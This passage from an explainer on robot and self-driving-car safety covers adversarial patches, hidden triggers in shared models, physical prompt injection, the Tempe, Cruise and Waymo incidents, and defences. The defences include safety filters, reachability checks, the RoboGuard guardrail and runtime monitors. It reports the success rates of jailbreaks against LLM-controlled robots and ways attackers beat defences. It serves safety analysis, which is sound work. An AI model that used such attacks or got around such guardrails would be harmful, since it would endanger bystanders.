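Wang and colleagues then designed patches with full knowledge of their defence. The patches that escaped detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only variants of one attack, on one model and one group of simulated tasks. The defence also does not cover patches that change how the robot sees other objects. For instance, a patch could make a glass look like a plastic cup without changing the arm's apparent position.

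A customer could also require proof that a company trained a model as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and that this approach is much harder to apply when the company also designs the training.

### Would these attacks work on a street?

Many attacks work less well outside a simulator. A printed pattern has to mislead the robot from different distances and angles, in changing light, while the robot moves and its camera adjusts the exposure. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) finds that real-world evidence for attacks on robots' perception is still weaker than digital evidence. In *AttackVLA* (2025), one patch worked 42.5% of the time on a real robot arm and two hidden triggers worked 20% and 50% of the time, less often than in simulation.

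Some patches have almost no effect when attackers keep them realistic. *RedPhys* (2026) tested 13 models that interpret physical scenes. The models made errors 32.9% of the time without an attack and 33.0% of the time with a patch restricted to small areas to keep it physically plausible.

Commercial products can also be harder to mislead than research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that some attacks worked every time on a particular function of one commercial system, but that most did not carry over to others. One likely reason is that many of these systems store the signs they detect. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding a stop sign in each image, and the car needs to detect the sign in only one of 30 images, the attack succeeds with a probability of $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. The true figure is probably higher,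 because consecutive images are not independent.

A successful false signal does not always cause a crash. According to *SoK* (2025), an analysis of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only under certain conditions, such as when the car relies mainly on lidar as it combines sensor data and the attack continues without long interruptions.

Written words seem to mislead models more reliably in real conditions than abstract patterns do. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), text placed in real scenes misled the tested models more than 80% of the time, and it still worked when the image was blurred or the viewing angle changed. This is plausible because engineers train such models to read signs from many angles.

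Attackers also have easier ways to cause harm. Someone who wants to stop a delivery robot can tip it over, and someone who wants to injure a person can do it without a robot. This is a good reason to expect few attacks with printed patterns on any one robot. It is less reassuring for triggers in shared models, because a trigger planted in a widely used model could be present in thousands of robots instead of just one.

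## How has unexpected behaviour in deployed robots endangered bystanders?

A bystander is a person near a robot who neither operates it nor agreed to be near it. A pedestrian near a driverless taxi is a bystander, while the taxi's passenger chose the ride. Unlike a factory worker beside a robot arm, the pedestrian has no safety training or emergency stop within reach, and may have only a second or two to notice that the machine is behaving oddly.

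### Energy and stopping distance

A robot of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. A two-tonne car at 45 mph (20.1 metres a second) has about 400,000 joules. A collision at that speed does the same damage whether the cause was a strange image, a worn part or a programming mistake. Halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy, so braking helps even when it comes too late to avoid a collision.

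The test car in the Tempe case below had software that limited braking to $a = 7$ m/s² and let it build up by at most $j = 5$ m/s² each second. Full braking therefore took $t = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to reach. From 45 mph, the stopping distance was

$$vt - \tfrac{1}{6}jt^3 + \frac{\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2\right)^2}{2a} \approx 42 \text{ metres}$$

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second needs three seconds to cross a lane 4.1 metres wide. If she steps into the lane when a car is 50 metres away, the car will reach her in two and a half seconds unless it brakes. Its software has to start braking within the first eight metres, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds.

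### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The car's software labelled every object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict where the object would go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably follow the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and restarted its prediction. It treated anything labelled "other" as standing still.

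| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
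| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The sensors had been detecting her for three seconds when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The new label had no history attached, so the software could not calculate that she was moving sideways. At that point the car was about 50 metres away and could still have stopped within its own braking limits.

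The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

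Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was about 22 metres from her when the one-second pause began. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off during automated driving.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of its operators, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk.

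Some of this was easy to foresee. According to KPBS (2019), investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs against crossing there. Uber had designed the one-second pause, so it was not unexpected behaviour.

The changing labels were harder to anticipate. The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian and so could use her measured speed. Tests with a person on foot and then a person riding a bicycle might have found nothing wrong, because the problem arose when the software kept changing its label for the same person. Uber later made two changes that don't require anyone to list the objects the software might mishandle. It made the software keep an object's history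 when the label changes, and brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, another car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then started moving again with her pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

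Fortune (2024) reported that the software had detected the person but classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the causes for Cruise. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the software had failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Together, these errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop.

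Pulling over is sensible after a sideswipe because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is one of the worst things a car can do when a person is underneath. Choosing the right action therefore depended on the same sensors and software that had just misjudged the collision. An engineer could have put "person under the car" on a list of test conditions, but the danger here also came from a second vehicle and three mistakes that occurred together.

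The case also shows that the people who keep such lists may not learn what happened in an incident. Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune describes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its own account, Cruise acknowledged that one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting with the department the morning after the crash.

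### Five Waymo recalls in twelve months

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls over how its cars behave. Waymo owns the cars and carries out these recalls by either changing the software or restricting where and when the cars drive. The recalls are a fairly good test of the thesis, because Waymo has far more driving data than most robot makers and still learned of these problems from cars in service.

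According to NHTSA's recall filing, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove past it, the first known case caused by a software update that August. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. By 17 November, every affected car had software that prioritised waiting for the bus over getting out of other vehicles' way.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) described a request that Waymo keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law. This would have narrowed the cars' operating domain, but the recall relied on new software instead.

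Most of the reported incidents came after that date, so NHTSA opened its query into the remedy on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The NTSB is also investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update.

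The query will examine, among other things, whether the later incidents have a different cause from the earlier ones. If they do, the single entry "stopped school bus" on the list covered at least two faults. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Later software may therefore have fixed the problem that the recall did not.

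After one of its cars drove into a flood in April 2026, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might be flooded. According to NHTSA's May filing, this was an interim remedy and Waymo was still developing the final one. The restrictions reduced the number of floods the cars would encounter but did not improve how the cars responded to them.

On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received and responded to information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane. According to NHTSA's filing, the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

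A car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 45 mph, and people working in a closed lane may have their backs to it.

Waymo suspended freeway trips again and changed the software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car down when it might be in one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that on 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

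The next day, a Waymo encountered a moving roadblock. Police in California sometimes slow a whole freeway by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on, so that a crew can clear debris or an accident. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he was confused the first time he saw this, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

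California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, saying its driverless operations there "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide soon afterwards. It filed a recall on 19 November and was still working on a remedy that would let the cars return to freeways.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Bagnell's forest drone failed similarly when it flew into trees that had left its camera's view. Waymo had finished updating the software to fix this fault on 6 November. Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488 and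 believes each of the two November recalls covers the entire fleet.

| Recall | Changed how the car drives | Narrowed the operating domain | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Yes | No | Most reported incidents came after the change |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Not at first | Yes | Final remedy still in development in May |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Yes | Temporarily | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
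| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Yes, before the recall | Yes, no freeway trips | Remedy still in development |
| Police directions, November 2026 | Yes, before the recall | No | Too early to judge |

Narrowing the domain works immediately, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, but it also removes a service that people were using. Improving the car's ability to handle closed lanes would be better for both passengers and the company, but those changes have had mixed results. The cars were entering closed lanes again little more than three months after freeway trips resumed.

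All five conditions are familiar. Learner drivers study school buses, roadworks and police signals, and Waymo's software already had features for school buses before the faulty update. The recalls are therefore better evidence that engineers can name a condition without knowing which versions of it will cause trouble than that they cannot think of the condition at all. A car may respond correctly to most cones and police officers, yet fail when it weighs the cones against another hazard or when something briefly hides the officer.

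Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems one recall at a time, as its cars encounter them. Each correction removes some risk, but if the hazards have a heavy tail, total risk may fall only slowly. The freeway incidents also show that even a known hazard can take several attempts to fix.

### Can the cars be safer than people and still need recalls?

Rivers cites Waymo's statement that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company's earlier figures were similar. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* lists 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its safety chief said the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer.

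Waymo describes its method as a comparison with statistically comparable human benchmarks. In general, such a comparison divides the number of crashes $c$ by the distance driven $m$, for the cars and for human drivers:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{c_{\text{cars}}/m_{\text{cars}}}{c_{\text{people}}/m_{\text{people}}}$$

Any comparison of serious crash rates between self-driving cars and human drivers depends on which crashes count as serious and whether both drove on the same kinds of road. It is also imprecise when there are few crashes. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the self-driving cars had one, the reduction would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 99.9%.

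The 95% figure comes from Waymo itself. Outsiders can check part of it because operators have to report crashes to the regulator, but a full check would also need the mileage and the human benchmark. BGR mentions that Ars Technica reviewed Waymo's published incidents in March 2025, well before the company announced the figure.

The figure is compatible with the recalls even if it is exactly right, because most of the behaviour that led to them caused no crash. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025. The 12 citations in the recall filing span about seven weeks, or about 14 million miles. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 27 reported crashes and 11 reported injuries over that distance. The 12 school-bus passes did not add to Waymo's crash and injury totals,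 because no car hit anyone.

Driverless cars could have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still be more dangerous in unusual conditions. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, 98 in ordinary traffic and two in unusual conditions such as roadworks at night. Driverless cars have no drunk or distracted drivers, so over the same distance they might have only one serious crash in ordinary traffic. If they had four in unusual conditions, their total would be five, which is 95% fewer overall but twice as many in unusual conditions. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low average crash rate should do little to reassure a road worker, whose risk from these cars comes mostly from unusual conditions.

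A regulator also has reason to act before anyone is hurt. Suppose one in every 1,000 illegal passes would hit a child. At the rate of the 12 citations, a child would be hit about once every 11 years. If Waymo had the 20,000 cars it reportedly plans to have and did not improve the software, a child would be hit about once every two years. The real intervals would be shorter, since not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

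A Waymo car also struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation, and its opening document records the injury. A collision alone does not show that the car behaved unexpectedly, because a child can run out too late for any driver to stop.

### Humanoid robots

In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a child at a demonstration. Humanoids are slower and much lighter than cars, but people stand closer to them. A leg with an effective mass of 5 kilograms swinging at 4 metres a second carries 40 joules, about as much as a 4-kilogram weight that has fallen one metre. A foot 70 centimetres above the floor would hit an adult in the thigh and a small child in the chest or face.

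A humanoid can also hurt someone by falling over. If the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram robot drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules. A humanoid is harder to stop safely than a car, because a car that loses power stays on its wheels, whereas a robot that balances on two legs may fall on whoever is beside it.

A kick like the one in June could have several causes, and they have very different implications for the thesis:

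- The robot may have been playing back a recorded routine without using its cameras. It would then have made the same movement in an empty room. The organisers' mistake was to let a child stand within reach, and a longer list of inputs would not have helped.
- A person may have been steering the robot by remote control and misjudged the distance, or not seen the child.
- A joint sensor or motor may have failed, so that the leg moved differently from what the policy commanded.
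- The robot may have been responding to the child. If a child leans on a humanoid, its balance policy may move a leg quickly to avoid a fall. Engineers who had tested the robot only with adults pushing at shoulder height might not expect the leg to go where the child was standing.

Only the last of these would be the kind of behaviour-changing input that makers struggle to list. A video of the kick would probably not settle the question, because a pre-recorded step and a balancing step can look alike. Investigators would need the robot's commands and sensor readings, as they had in Tempe.

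Balance policies can also fail without a bystander's involvement. Technicians might, for example, hang a humanoid from a hoist and switch on a policy trained with the robot's feet on the ground. When the body tilts, the policy pushes with a leg to correct it. There is no floor to push against, so the tilt remains and the policy pushes harder. The swinging legs tilt the body further, and within seconds the robot may be thrashing about, even though every part is working normally. Having the feet off the ground is a simple condition to test once somebody has thought of it.

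### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Cause | Support for the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | A person whose label kept changing, a distracted operator and a deliberate delay in braking | Partial |
| San Francisco, 2023 | A person under the car and three errors about the collision | Direct |
| School buses | An update that changed how older features behaved | Direct for the first fault |
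| Flooded road | Water that the car detected but did not stop for | Partial, since floods are easy to foresee |
| Freeway construction zones and closed lanes | Zones that the software missed or ranked too low | Direct at first, weaker for repeats |
| Police directions | An officer whom something briefly hid | Direct |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Under investigation | None yet |
| Humanoid kick, 2026 | Any of four, judging by the kick alone | None without the robot's records |

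None of the car cases whose causes are known was explained by a hardware fault. In Tempe, the NTSB found no relevant mechanical defect, and the automated driving system had reported no sensor failures. Exponent traced the dragging in San Francisco to the car's wrong conclusions about the collision, and Waymo's remedies were software changes and driving restrictions. The cars also detected much of what they needed to avoid. The Uber car's sensors detected Herzberg for 5.6 seconds, and the Waymo in the flood detected the water.

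The repeated closed-lane incidents do not fully support either side. Waymo knew by October 2026 that construction zones were a problem, so the later incidents are not evidence that the condition had gone unlisted. But even with the condition listed, data from earlier failures and a software change designed for it, Waymo still could not say which closed lanes its cars would enter.

These cases don't show how common each cause is, because they include only incidents that became public. Waymo found its first school-bus incident by monitoring its own cars, and no police officer had issued a citation for it. A company with weaker monitoring might have missed the incident.

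## Can a robot be kept safe without a list of its inputs?

Uber's change to emergency braking after the Tempe crash did not depend on a list of objects. A safety filter takes this idea further by overriding any action that could lead to a state defined as unsafe, whatever input prompted the action. Its designers describe what the robot may do, which is often much simpler than describing everything it may sense.

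### A speed limit that depends only on distance

Suppose a wheeled robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still. It takes $t = 0.2$ seconds to react and then brakes at $a = 2$ m/s². The designers want it to stop at least 30 centimetres from the person. If $x$ is the distance that remains after subtracting those 30 centimetres, the robot can stop in time from speed $v$ as long as

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le x$$

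Solving for $v$ gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\max}(x) = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ax} - at$$

Many times a second, the filter repeats three steps:

1. It receives the speed that the policy proposes.
2. It takes the measured distance to the person and calculates $v_{\max}$.
3. It sends the motors the lower of the two speeds.

If the robot starts at a safe speed, it can always stop in time, because the filter never lets it go too fast to do so. The reaction time has to include the wait for the next measurement.

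A person approaching at speed $u$ also covers $u(t + v/a)$ metres while the robot reacts and brakes, so the limit must be lower. The table gives the limit in metres per second.

| Distance left | Person stands still | Person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s | Child runs towards it at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 m | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 m | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The guarantee does not depend on how the policy works. It would hold even if the policy had one of the hidden triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, as long as the trigger did not also change the measured distance.

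### Checking everywhere the robot could go

Robots that turn and steer need a more general calculation, called reachability analysis. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, applied it to small wheeled robots steered by GPT-4o, a large language model. The model receives a text with the robot's position, its laser range readings and the distance to the goal, and it outputs the next few movements. Before the robot moves, a safety layer calculates the set $R_k$ of all states the robot could be in after $k$ steps:

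$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(s, u_k) + w \;:\; s \in R_k,\; w \in W \,\}$$

Here $f$ is the robot's response to command $u_k$, and $W$ contains every disturbance the designers allow for. If each step can add an error of up to one centimetre forwards or backwards, then after three steps the robot could be anywhere within a six-centimetre range along its path. The researchers did not know $f$ exactly, so they used 600 steps of recorded driving to calculate a larger set that contains the true one.

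If this set touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the plan. If it finds no safe plan in time, the robot continues with the previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The proof of safety works step by step, beginning with the robot able to stay where it is. At every later moment, the robot has either a newly checked plan or the rest of an older one, so it can always stop without hitting anything.

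The robots had no collisions in the reported tests. Each check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, while the language model could produce at most 1.5 plans a second. Because the method looks several steps ahead, a simulated robot could pass within 10 centimetres of obstacles, compared with 50 centimetres for a simpler filter that looked only one step ahead.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that disturbances stay within $W$. Hafez and colleagues point to related methods that handle moving obstacles and limited sensor range. But their simulated robot's laser took one reading every five degrees in a single horizontal plane. Two metres away, neighbouring readings are 17 centimetres apart, so a single scan could miss a chair leg. The laser would also miss a tabletop above its plane.

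The speed limit has the same weakness. If a sensor always overstates the distance by one metre, the filter still allows 1.3 metres a second when the robot reaches the person. If the software fails to detect the person, the filter sets no limit. Similar faults have occurred in vehicles or been shown to be possible. Uber's software predicted that Herzberg was standing still or following a lane, and Sato and colleagues hid objects from a moving vehicle's lidar.

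A filter can avoid having to recognise people by treating every object as a person. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe such a rule for a factory robot in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The rule compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. They consider it too conservative for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. To tell the two apart, the filter needs learned vision, whose mistakes it was supposed to guard against. A home robot also has to touch things, and a filter that kept its gripper 30 centimetres from every object would prevent it from picking up a cup.

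The physical assumptions can fail too. The filter allows the robot in the example two metres to stop from 2.5 metres a second. On a wet floor that halves its braking, the robot needs 3.5 metres. Engineers can assume the weaker braking from the start, but this lowers the speed limit at two metres to 1.8 metres a second, even on dry floors.

Even so, the filter replaces an enormous list of inputs with a few quantities, such as braking strength and the fastest a person might approach. Engineers can measure these and add a margin, so filters are the strongest reply to the thesis when the danger is a collision.

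### Rules for robots that follow instructions

A robot's plan can be dangerous even if it involves no collision, such as a plan to park in front of an emergency exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots whose plans come from a language model. Its designers write a few general rules, and the experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

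The robot builds a map of places and objects as it works. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, reads the map and turns the rules into specific constraints, such as not entering the area where a particular person is standing. It writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces any plan that violates them.

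Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, instructions worded to make a language model do something it would normally refuse. They used 70 requests for seven kinds of harm, such as knocking a shelf onto a bystander, in three types of simulated environments.

| Test in simulation | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks carried out | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests made directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
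| Strongest jailbreak prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak by an attacker who can inspect RoboGuard and its map | Not tested | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, all 35 jailbreaks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. Blocking 35 attempts in a row can rule out only failure rates above about 8%, and the requests were variations on seven themes, so they were not independent. An attacker can also keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, twenty attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success.

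RoboGuard's final plan is proven to always satisfy the constraints, so the remaining failures occurred when the second language model wrote the wrong constraints or left one out. In some tests, for example, the model needed to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map.

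RoboGuard's designers therefore do not have to list dangerous situations, and the measured benefit is large. But a learned model now determines what counts as dangerous, and nobody can list all the maps that would make it omit a constraint.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it. The arm might move with the same speed and force as when it hands one to an adult. A filter that checks only positions, speeds and forces would then not override the motion.

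Conventional filters need a set of unsafe physical states, but when a robot hands someone food, the danger depends on who that person is and what they will do with it. Sometimes the relevant fact is not visible in the room, such as a guest's peanut allergy. Harm can also come long after the few seconds that a collision filter checks, as when a blanket left on a space heater catches fire after the robot has gone. Sinha and colleagues call it "infeasible" to enumerate all such constraints. Zheng and colleagues note that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise precisely.

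Large language models give reasonable grounds to question these expert judgements. A model trained on much of the web has probably learned that small round foods can choke infants, so it could stop the robot even if no engineer had thought of blueberries. Sinha and colleagues include such models among the promising approaches, but note that the guardrail may need as broad an understanding as the robot it protects. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to voting programs also applies. If engineers train the guardrail and the robot's policy on similar data, the two are more likely to fail in the same situations.

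Better judgement cannot make up for missing information. A robot without a sense of smell may serve spoiled milk, and a robot without memory may lift a jar by the lid it loosened a minute ago.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot's inputs and actions during use and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. Developers can build one from examples of normal operation, which are easy to collect, without listing the dangers. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. Sinha and colleagues ask what would count as an unfamiliar input for a model trained on web data.

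Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoided this problem by monitoring results instead of appearance. They trained a robot arm to grasp mugs and calculated, with 99% confidence, that it would fail on at most 10% of mugs like those in training. Suppose it then fails on a share $c$ of $n$ new objects, where $c$ is above 10%. If its true failure rate is still no more than 10%, the probability of a result at least this bad is at most

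$$e^{-2n(c-0.1)^2}$$

For a robot that fails every time, this is 20% after one attempt, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after three attempts on the real arm. In drone simulations, it did not respond to changes that did not affect performance, whereas two standard detectors did.

This detector can respond only after the robot has done badly, which is acceptable for dropped bowls but not for collisions with children. Near misses can sometimes be used in place of failures. In the drone experiments, Farid and colleagues measured how close the drone came to obstacles, so they could detect a problem without a crash.

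Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, used a method that does not need to know whether the robot succeeded. A neural network tries to tell new sensor data from old. If nothing has changed, it can only guess. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.46 after each correct answer and by 0.54 after each wrong one. With $S_n$ correct answers out of $n$, the score is

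$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

The average of 1.46 and 0.54 is 1, so guessing leaves the expected score unchanged. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the probability that the score ever reaches 100 by guessing is at most 1%. Thirteen correct answers in a row are enough to reach 100.

In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing by camera, a method by Hindy and colleagues raised an alarm after an average of 15 samples when the camera images became noisy, and after 22 when the aircraft moved to a new airport. An earlier method needed 38 and 63 samples. Hindy and colleagues ran one monitor on the images and another on the system's outputs, which helped them tell a faulty camera from a new place. But they designed the method for gradual shifts. If a child runs in front of a robot once, the monitor gets only one sample, which can raise its score from 1 to at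 most 1.46.

Failure detectors for vision-language-action models are designed to warn of failures during a run. Some raise an alarm when a model's new plan contradicts its last one. Others look for patterns in the network's internal activity that preceded earlier failures. Consistency checks can still miss a policy whose plans agree with each other but are wrong, such as the one in Zhou and colleagues' tests that kept closing its gripper where a missing bottle usually stood.

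There is also a limit that no better detector can overcome. Let $F$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $U$ that of unfamiliar ones. For any monitor that judges one input at a time,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid U) \le P(\text{alarm} \mid F) + \mathrm{TV}(F, U)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The folded cloth with paint inside looks exactly like a clean one, so the distance is 0, and a monitor that receives only the image raises equally many alarms for both. Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably for every possible pair of distributions. They also found restricted settings in which learning is possible, so the result does not make monitors useless.

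### How many alarms are false

Suppose a home robot does 100 tasks a day and one task in 10,000 becomes dangerous. A very good monitor detects 99% of the dangerous tasks and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the safe ones. The probability that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 1\%$$

The owner gets about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every 100 days, and may well start to ignore the alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Engineers can lower the rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more real dangers.

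If each alarm takes three minutes of a remote operator's time, 10,000 such robots would need 500 hours of help a day. Calls can also arrive together, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots which ask for help too readily can overwhelm operators and cause delays. False alarms matter much less if the robot responds only by slowing down for a few seconds.

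### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback is what the robot does when it can no longer continue safely. Zheng and colleagues mention several, including asking a person to intervene, staying within a restricted area and switching to a more cautious controller. The simplest is to stop. Hafez and colleagues rely on stopping in their proof, and they assume that a robot can stay where it is indefinitely once it has braked.

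A small wheeled robot can usually be kept safe without a list of its inputs, because it can stop when something goes wrong. Stopping is riskier for other robots. A car that stops may block a road, and pulling over can be worse, as it was when a Cruise taxi did so with a woman trapped underneath. A robot that freezes while helping someone out of bed may leave that person half-supported. The right fallback depends on the situation, so engineers still need a list of situations and fallbacks, though it is far shorter than a list of inputs.

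A two-legged robot may fall when it loses power, so Agility Robotics fitted its humanoid Digit with a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes this as keeping the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cutting the power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay on until the robot can stop without falling over. This requires a working balance controller, so the stop may not help if that controller caused the emergency.

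The company's newer Digit 5 can also sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. A lower robot has less far to fall. But if it needed two seconds to get down, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover 2.8 metres, and someone coming round a corner may already be closer than that. Agility's chief technology officer said that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects, so this fallback also relies on the sensors.

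### Slower and weaker robots

Designers can also accept that a robot will sometimes touch people, and make the contact harmless. The survey *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. If a robot never exceeds such limits, a person should be able to tolerate its contact even when its sensors miss that person completely.

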